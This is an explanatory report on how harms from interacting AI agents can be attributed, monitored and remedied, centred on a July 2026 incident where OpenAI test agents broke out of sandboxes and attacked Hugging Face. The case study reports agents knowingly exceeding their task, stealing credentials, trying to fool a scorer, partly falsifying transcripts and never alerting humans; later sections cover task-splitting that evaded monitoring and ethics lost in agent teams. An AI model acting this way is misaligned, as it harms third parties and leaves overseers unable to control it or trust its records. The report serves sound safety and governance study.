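# Attribution, Oversight and Remedy When AI Agents Interact

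## The three functions and who could supply them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers its user, an agent also deals with websites, companies and other agents on the user's behalf, so it can harm people who never chose to use it. Those people need a way to find out who was behind the agent, stop the damage and put it right. Everyone who deals with agents also has an interest in the terms on which agents deal with each other. Better training, which changes how each agent behaves, can help meet these needs, and so can technical systems and rules outside the agents. How to divide the work between them is a question for computer scientists, lawyers and policymakers.

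### Agents and the parties around them

Most agents now in use run on a large language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model plans a step towards its task. Software around the model carries out the step with the available tools, then feeds the result back to the model, which plans again. The loop lets the agent try different approaches and adapt to what happens. The study cautions that words such as "plan" and "negotiate" describe a pattern of behaviour and do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

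An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory, tools and history. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare instances to running programs on a computer, which each have their own process number even if they are copies of the same program. Two instances of one product can have different users and behave differently, which may justify treating them differently. But copies also share defects, so a single flaw can appear across a whole population of instances, as Reid and colleagues point out.

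An ordinary purchase can show which parties are involved when an agent acts. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by Aashis Luitel, a shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. Suppose also that the retailer uses its own agent to answer enquiries and take orders, so two companies' agents arranged the sale.

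The shopper is the shopping agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats authority as a property of the relationship between agent and principal rather than of the agent itself. Inspecting the agent alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the shopper allowed the purchase.

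The operator is the company that offers the shopping service. It deploys the agent and holds the account the agent runs on. The operator is often also the principal, as the retailer is for its own sales agent. The model vendor hosts the language model that an agent calls and keeps logs of those calls. A counterparty is any person, website or other agent that an agent deals with, so the two agents in the shirt sale are each other's counterparties.

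Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "principals" to mean itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. For questions of responsibility, it is more useful to limit the term to the person who gave the instruction, because this separates that person from the companies that made and ran the software.

When the shopper disputes the charge, each company consults its own records. The retailer finds an order from the shopper's account, the operator finds the instruction not to buy, and the payment service finds the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. Fortune traces this gap to the way online services grant access. A user approves access once, and the application then presents a token, a kind of digital pass, whenever it uses the service. A token from an approval weeks ago may still work at checkout today, while only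 the operator has today's instruction not to buy. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may likewise see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) observes that the model vendor sees the calls to its model and the account that made them, but none of the agent's actions in the outside world. The person affected by those actions sees them but not the account.

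Sales with an agent on both sides are still at an early stage. Reid and colleagues interviewed a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely set out to connect agents with one another. Most used agents for internal work that staff or software could check, or gave them narrow customer-service roles. But consumers' own agents had begun to appear as "users" of those services. The interviews cover one moment and cannot show how common such encounters are, but they suggest that the first meetings between companies' agents are largely unplanned.

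### What a harmed person needs

Chan and colleagues divide the work needed around agents into three functions: attribution, shaping interactions, and response (detecting and remedying harmful actions).

Attribution links an action to the agent instance, operator or principal behind it. For the person harmed, it has to identify someone who can answer for what happened. This does not require agents to display their owners' names in public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and release it when legal action requires it, much as internet providers can share subscriber details with criminal investigators.

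Reid and colleagues use "attribution" in a more demanding sense, to mean assigning causal responsibility for an outcome. A retailer might know whose agent placed the order but not whether the fault lay in the shopper's wording, the shopping agent's handling of it, or a misleading message from the retailer's own sales agent. When many agents are involved, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards, and some outcomes have no single point of failure. Identifying which agent in a team, and which step, caused the team's task to fail is a separate research problem called failure attribution.

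Shaping interactions means setting the terms on which agents deal with their counterparties. It helps potential victims mostly before any harm occurs. For example, the shop's checkout might hold an order until the shopper confirms it, or a third party might hold a deposit that a seller forfeits by failing to deliver. It can also help afterwards, since a record of whether the shopper explicitly approved the order is evidence about who should bear the loss.

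Response begins with detection, which is hard when the effects fall on strangers. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that passes infectious code or instructions to another agent. Whoever deployed the first agent would not observe the damage to the second. Remedy means stopping the harm, undoing it or compensating for it. The shopper needs the retailer to cancel the order and the payment service to return the money, and probably wants to withdraw the agent's access to the account. Some harms cannot be undone, so if an agent controlling a robot injures someone, the only remedy left is compensation.

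Progress on the functions is uneven. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, finds the strongest convergence around attribution, through identity credentials made for agents. It judges that the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm is less mature, and that most monitoring tools operate within individual systems.

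The Cooperative AI Foundation's September 2026 announcement, *New Memo*, uses a different grouping, with five areas for action: identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise. Identifying agents corresponds to attribution, and monitoring and reporting belong to response. Evaluation here means testing how agents behave with other systems. It is closest to what Chan and colleagues call certification, which gives counterparties verifiable claims about an agent. Incentives such as liability and insurance fit the three functions less easily because they depend on rules and on bodies that enforce them.

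### Alignment, infrastructure and institutions

Technical alignment changes the agent by training and instructing its model to behave as intended. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models, and the company uses it in training them. In the shirt sale, an aligned agent would reliably heed the words "do not buy it".

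Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence their interactions and their effects on their environments. The definition excludes what an agent needs simply to run, such as memory systems and cloud computing. For the shirt sale, infrastructure might be a checkout that rejects any order without proof that the shopper approved that specific purchase. The checkout would stop the order even if the agent had ignored its instruction.

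An institution is a set of rules together with the bodies or procedures that apply and enforce them, such as courts, regulators or a market's rulebook. United States law, for instance, lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Lawmakers or a court must decide whether a rule of that kind covers an order from the shopper's own agent, and improving the agent or the checkout would not settle the question.

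Chan and colleagues explain the difference between alignment and infrastructure by comparing agents with drivers. Alignment is like training the driver, and infrastructure is like adding traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras to the road. The comparison extends to institutions, since licensing authorities decide who may drive, legislators set the speed limits, and courts decide who pays after a collision. A single speeding fine can depend on both infrastructure and institutions. The camera photographs a number plate, a registry connects the plate to a keeper, and a court enforces the fine against anyone who refuses to pay.

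The comparison fails for penalties. A court can fine a driver or take away a licence, but AI agents are not legal entities, and Reid and colleagues note that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents, whose identities are transient. Penalties have to reach a person or company behind the agent, so an institution needs attribution before it can impose them.

Chan and colleagues exclude laws and regulatory action from "infrastructure". They describe infrastructure as "a platform for policies and norms" and say that it is not a complete solution. For example, tying an agent to a legal identity doesn't settle how to allocate liability for what the agent did. They also call infrastructure and training "often complementary". A certification system, for example, could warn others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, as web browsers flag sites without a secure connection.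 Developers would then have a reason to build those safeguards in.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also treats infrastructure and institutions separately, and concludes that technical solutions need robust policies alongside them. The two categories overlap in places. The Consensus lists contracting mechanisms for agents under institutions, whereas Chan and colleagues' infrastructure proposals include escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides have performed. An escrow service combines infrastructure and institutions, since it needs both software to hold the money and rules about when to release it.

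Who can supply infrastructure and rules depends on whose agents interact. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation that governs every agent can choose the controls and impose them on the whole system. Several organisations that deploy agents into a shared marketplace can bind themselves to a common framework, but none controls the others' agents. The open internet has no central authority, and common standards hold only among those who adopt them voluntarily. The shirt sale belongs to the open internet unless the shopping service and the retailer have both joined a common scheme.

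### Three test cases

A mechanism that works when everyone means well may fail when someone does not. Three cases illustrate this: a well-behaved agent, a careless operator and a malicious operator.

Harm can arise when several AI agents interact, even if each does what its principal intends and its operator has set it up with care. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with compatible aims fail to work together; conflict, where their aims clash; and collusion, where they cooperate at the expense of others. For example, if two retailers each tell a pricing agent to protect profits and the agents settle on high prices, shoppers pay more even though neither agent has disobeyed anyone.

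A careless operator means no harm but deploys an agent with too broad a goal, faulty settings or too little supervision. Chocron and colleagues describe an agent, told to reduce customer cancellations, that finds guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. In another of their examples, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms a third party's service with requests. They also count as unintentional the harm done when an agent reads hidden instructions on a web page and starts sending out private data, although whoever wrote those instructions does intend harm.

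A malicious operator deploys the agent to cause harm. Chocron and colleagues mention a romance-scam agent that talks with hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only an invented persona. They sort harms by the operator's intent because intent determines whether a method of tracing agents must withstand someone trying to defeat it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly distinguishes accidents from malicious users when it considers what alignment training can prevent.

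Chan and colleagues expect communication protocols and devices that enforce agreements to matter most where agents fail to cooperate, which can happen even among well-behaved agents. They think monitoring that lets a person step in, and tools for undoing actions, are most useful against misuse and misalignment. Methods of identifying agents help in both cases.

The cases also differ in how likely operators are to cooperate with a mechanism. For example, a careful operator will attach an agent ID, a unique identifier for an agent instance, while a careless one may forget to. A malicious operator has every reason to omit the ID or use a stolen one, so the ID offers protection only if counterparties can recognise false IDs and refuse to deal with agents that have none.

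## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack was a real-world test of attribution, the shaping of interactions, and response. OpenAI was the agents' principal, operator and model vendor, so a single company had the records of what they did. OpenAI still did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

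### From a test to an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each task specifies a flaw in a program that the agent must use to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, according to its technical report on the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent.

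OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and agents noticed traces of each other there. On 8 July, an agent stuck on its task used the service to leave a message asking for help, and others replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

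Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. However, they believed the scoring program would read their records and reject any flag obtained this way, so they looked for ways to fool it.

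In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that most agents seemed more interested in how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled about 60 as mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

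### Connecting the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face detected it with AI-assisted monitoring and had a log of more than 17,000 events, but did not know which model powered the agents. It thought they might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It reported the attack to the police but could not name a suspect. Hugging Face was in the position that Chocron and colleagues describe, where the victim sees an agent's actions but not the account behind them.

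The two companies' accounts give the following sequence.

| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and share them on the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in and spread through its systems until it locks them out | Does not notice the attack |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible | |
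| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Investigates an alert about its own systems and begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The alert of 19 July concerned a separate intrusion, in which agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Willison (2026) describes what happened next in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. In his account, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because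 of the attack, and only then realised that its own agents were the attackers.

OpenAI's technical report supports this version of events but shows that the credentials were only the first clue. Because they matched, the two companies might have been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's software service and the same outside account. The report does not say when Hugging Face first noticed these two details.

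The connection therefore depended on the two companies comparing evidence, which they did because the agents had also attacked OpenAI. An agent ID might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, but these agents were using other people's credentials and had little reason to attach an ID. Searching OpenAI's records after the 16 July disclosure might have worked better, but OpenAI's report mentions no such search before the 19 July alert.

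The agents' use of other people's systems also made it harder to tell who was involved. They had taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account of this application on 30 July, saying that an unknown third party had set it up and that ExploitGym's maintainers had taken no part in OpenAI's test.

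Tracing actions to individual agents was easier for investigators with access to OpenAI's records. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI model search the agents' transcripts, which recorded their actions and written reasoning. The model found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and a likely source for six more. Hugging Face could not have done this, because it had no access to the transcripts.

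### How the agents worked together

The agents soon began to organise their work. One with an unusually large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent hundreds of assignments to others. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Many recipients delegated parts of their work to other agents. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face itself and divided it into "lanes" for different agents.

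The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO to block a proposal. These rules worked unevenly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent complaining that a peer had ignored its requests to pause. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the results could help hundreds of others.

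Anyone on the board could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, so that others could check which messages came from the same agent. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures helped agents recognise each other but did not link any of them to OpenAI. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

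Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in.

Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. One agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent obeyed. The agent that cast the veto had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first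 break-in.

No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone but did not look for one. Some treated the message board itself as the authority they should report to.

### Stopping the attack and repairing the damage

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems by locking the agents out on 13 July, but activity had already fallen by then. Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs, but do not know what it was.

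Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious warning would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face's staff access to models with fewer restrictions.

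OpenAI began containment only after the alert of 19 July. Its staff stopped the test, shut down 311 software repositories that agents had used to communicate, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They removed the shared software service from the research environment and rebuilt the systems that agents had compromised. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

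Some of the harm could not be undone, because the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and placed some private data in public locations. Replacing credentials prevents further access but does not retrieve data that has already been copied. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says he believes that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", but that does not settle whether OpenAI is liable.

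### The dispute over the outside investigation

OpenAI's first announcement left many questions open. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted OpenAI to share far more so that others could learn from the incident. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August.

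OpenAI set the period the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, and the later break-in at OpenAI. The researchers could not run the main model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

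OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, which began with about 80 transcripts. After the second visit, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts supplied so far covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The third visit raised coverage to just over 90%. The researchers did not learn until then that agents had partly falsified about 7% of the transcripts examined, though every case they found was a small and obvious test.

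The researchers accepted no payment but used an estimated $400,000 of free computing credits to have AI agents read the transcripts. They warned that depending on AI agents could weaken the investigation, Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. The agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers saw no sign of deliberate deception but were not confident they would have caught it.

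Critics objected that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation sets its scope, can edit its report and decides whether to invite the investigators again. They argued that three people with a few days on site could not investigate the incident adequately, and that the excluded questions were among the most important. Some wanted the law to guarantee investigators access after serious incidents and the freedom to publish what they find.

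Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and wants them to keep sharing information about such incidents voluntarily. A harsher approach might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in at all. The researchers acknowledge that these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but stand by their conclusions.

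Their admission supports the critics' worry about dependence on the company's goodwill, but the report also contains much that embarrasses OpenAI. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the report far more revealing than OpenAI's account, which he criticised for a lack of self-reflection about decisions and safety culture. The report's narrow scope is a more serious limitation, because the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the causes in training and the failures in its response, which the researchers did not check.

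### Failed alignment and missing outside controls

The attack was a failure of alignment. The instructions for each task told the agent to use only the specified flaw, and many agents knew they were going further. OpenAI traces this partly to training that had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common over one training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and believes they extended this cooperation to unapproved channels.

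After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents compromised systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the agents with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. However, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in July, and a single agent's message was enough to start the board.

The incident shows what happened when alignment failed and outside controls were weak. The shared software service was not designed to keep its users apart, and OpenAI had not planned for agents using it to communicate. Of the three test cases, the careless operator comes closest to describing OpenAI. Because these agents were misaligned, the incident cannot show whether well-behaved agents would also need outside controls.

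OpenAI also missed several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced unusual activity to ExploitGym agents that were using such a board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. When agents overloaded the software service on 4 July, the leaders of the response did not understand why the board mattered. Their staff repaired the service, which also erased the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. Agents had a new board the next day. Staff had already seen the warning signs, so better detection alone would not have prevented this. They also needed a procedure for passing on those signs and stopping the test.

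OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made it in hindsight. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

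The agent that refused to join shows how alignment and outside controls depend on each other. Hundreds of other agents carried on despite its refusal. To help Hugging Face, the agent would have had to report what it saw, and OpenAI would have needed a channel for such reports and someone ready to act on them.

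## What aligning each agent can and cannot supply

If training succeeded and every AI agent behaved as its developers intended, each agent would say truthfully whom it served, follow the rules, report its own errors and stop when a person asked it to. The attack on Hugging Face would probably never have begun. But some parts of attribution, interaction and response do not depend on how an agent behaves. It is also unclear what "as intended" means when agents serve people whose interests conflict.

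### What good behaviour leaves undone

An aligned shopping agent will answer honestly when a retailer asks who sent it. A dishonest agent can give the same answer, so the retailer cannot tell from the answer alone whether an agent is honest. Chan and colleagues divide identity binding, which links an agent to a legal identity, into two steps, first authenticating the identity and then connecting it to the agent or its actions. Both steps need evidence from outside the agent, as does certifying facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use.

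Good judgement can replace only some of this proof. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted informants, one of which lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while its more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A retailer that meets an unknown agent usually has no second report to compare.

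An agent may also not know what its work contributes to. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then passed these to other instances of Claude. Each instance could do its part without seeing anything objectionable. Anthropic's monitoring failed for much the same reason. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring agents one at a time does not catch this kind of attack, so someone has to examine their activity together.

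The hackers were malicious operators. An agent aligned in the narrowest sense does what its principal intends, so it serves such people as faithfully as anyone else. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever this helps its principal. Developers can train agents to refuse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, and describes building the corrigible kind with safeguards against misuse as an unsolved problem. Malicious operators can also look for a model that does not refuse. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites research finding that safety training is relatively easy to remove from open-weight models. Other people's well-behaved agents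 would still have to deal with agents built on those altered models.

Alignment helps more with response, but only partly. An aligned agent that has ordered the wrong shirt can admit the mistake and stop buying. It cannot make the retailer take the shirt back, and it has no money of its own to compensate anyone.

Aligning each agent also leaves disagreements between people unresolved. An agent may answer to its developer, the company that deploys it and the person using it, and their interests can differ. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* argues that resolving such conflicts partly means choosing whose interests take precedence, and that technical work cannot make that choice. The same choice arises when each person has a separate agent.

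### Ten agents and one shared service

Suppose ten people share an online service, each with their own agent. Each agent can send one extra request, which is worth 1 to its user but slows the service, so all ten users, including its own, lose 0.2. The sender's user comes out 0.8 ahead however many other agents send, because an agent's choice does not change what its user loses from the others' requests. An agent that does the best it can for its own user will therefore send.

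If all ten agents send, each user gains 1 and loses 2 (ten times 0.2), ending at minus 1. If no agent had sent, each user would have ended at 0.

| Agents that send | Result for each sender's user | Result for each other user | Total for all ten users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| 9 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −9 |
| 10 | −1 | – | −10 |

An agent that refuses to send leaves its own user 0.8 worse off and the other nine users 1.8 better off in total. Whether that counts as aligned depends on the target its developers chose. An agent aligned to its user sends, while one aligned to the welfare of everyone affected refuses. Between these extremes, if an agent gives another user's loss *w* times the weight of its own user's, sending has a value of 0.8 − 1.8*w*, so the agent refuses once *w* exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44.

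Großmann, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment. Here even one user's instructions and interests can conflict. The instruction "Get this done as fast as you can" favours sending, but the user's interests favour an arrangement under which nobody sends. An agent cannot create that arrangement by refusing alone. If the other nine send, its user ends at minus 1.8, the worst result in the table.

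All ten users would do better under a rule against extra requests. A loyal agent could accept the rule on its user's behalf if it knew that the rule bound the other nine too. The service could also charge more than 0.8 for each extra request, so that sending one would leave any single user worse off. Agents acting only for their own users would then produce the good outcome. Someone other than the agents has to set the rule or the price.

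Anthropic saw something similar when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. The agents may have failed to foresee the congestion, rather than decided that each extra request would be worthwhile.

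### Teams that share a goal

The users in the ten-agent example have conflicting interests, but teams can also behave worse than their members when everyone is working towards the same goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. Ten of the tasks were to write a consulting proposal, and drew on US federal agencies' past actions against companies. In one, a regional bank wants to increase its market share and profits, an aim that had led Countrywide Financial to a settlement over discriminatory lending. The other two were to program a news recommender and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

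With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the proposals, the ethics score measured adherence to principles adapted from Claude's constitution. Single agents refused more of the consulting jobs, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but leaving refusals out only reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. Because an AI model did the scoring, the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals without telling them which kind of system wrote each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' proposals 0.38.

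The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers divided the work into narrow subtasks, and ethical limits they left out of a subtask tended to disappear. For example, agents that prepared financial projections raised no concerns, while agents that could see the whole project did. Objections also did not spread. When agents raised ethical concerns, their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The one agent that refused to attack Hugging Face had just as little effect on the others.

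Better training of the model sometimes nearly closed the ethics gap between teams and single agents. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' deficit shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the news task it stayed at 0.14. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

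*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, shows that newer models had not solved the problem. The researchers tested five Claude models on versions of the same tasks, running most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. In the sepsis task, the agents had to write a program that decided whether to treat or discharge each of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. They were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating just the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% would push the average above $1,400, and the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

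In the basic team, a project manager divided the program among eight coders, who could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of its model working alone, or even from the same team's record on another task.

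Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem to someone else. They had an AI model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for the three behaviours. Diffusion of responsibility fits the news task less well, because the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap there only with Opus 4.7.

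The results of the attempted fixes also suggest that responsibility matters. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap, but giving one coder that duty, with permission to change anyone's code, often did. The most reliable fix combined this safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. Even then, Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind on the news task. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead, since it did not make agents test more or find more problems. The researchers infer that the document made each coder more cautious.

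A team that missed more patients also saved more money, so it struck a different balance between two goals that no program could meet at once. Calling the result less aligned assumes that the single agent's balance was the right one. The study is also limited to Claude models.

The successful fix consists of instructions to agents, so a defender of alignment could fairly credit it to alignment. It also required someone to design the team as a whole and decide which agent would have authority over the others. A single operator can do that, but nobody can appoint a safety lead when agents from rival companies meet in a market.

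### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion between users' agents

Hammond and colleagues identify three ways that interacting agents can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. When agents serve different people, improving each agent helps with these failures to different degrees. Agents that miscoordinate have compatible aims, so more skill or information may be enough. Agents in conflict may need someone to decide between them. Collusion gets worse as agents become better at cooperating.

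In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when several people's agents draw on one resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody, with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. The coordinator did better in all four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them.

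| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for computing jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip. One user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the team did.

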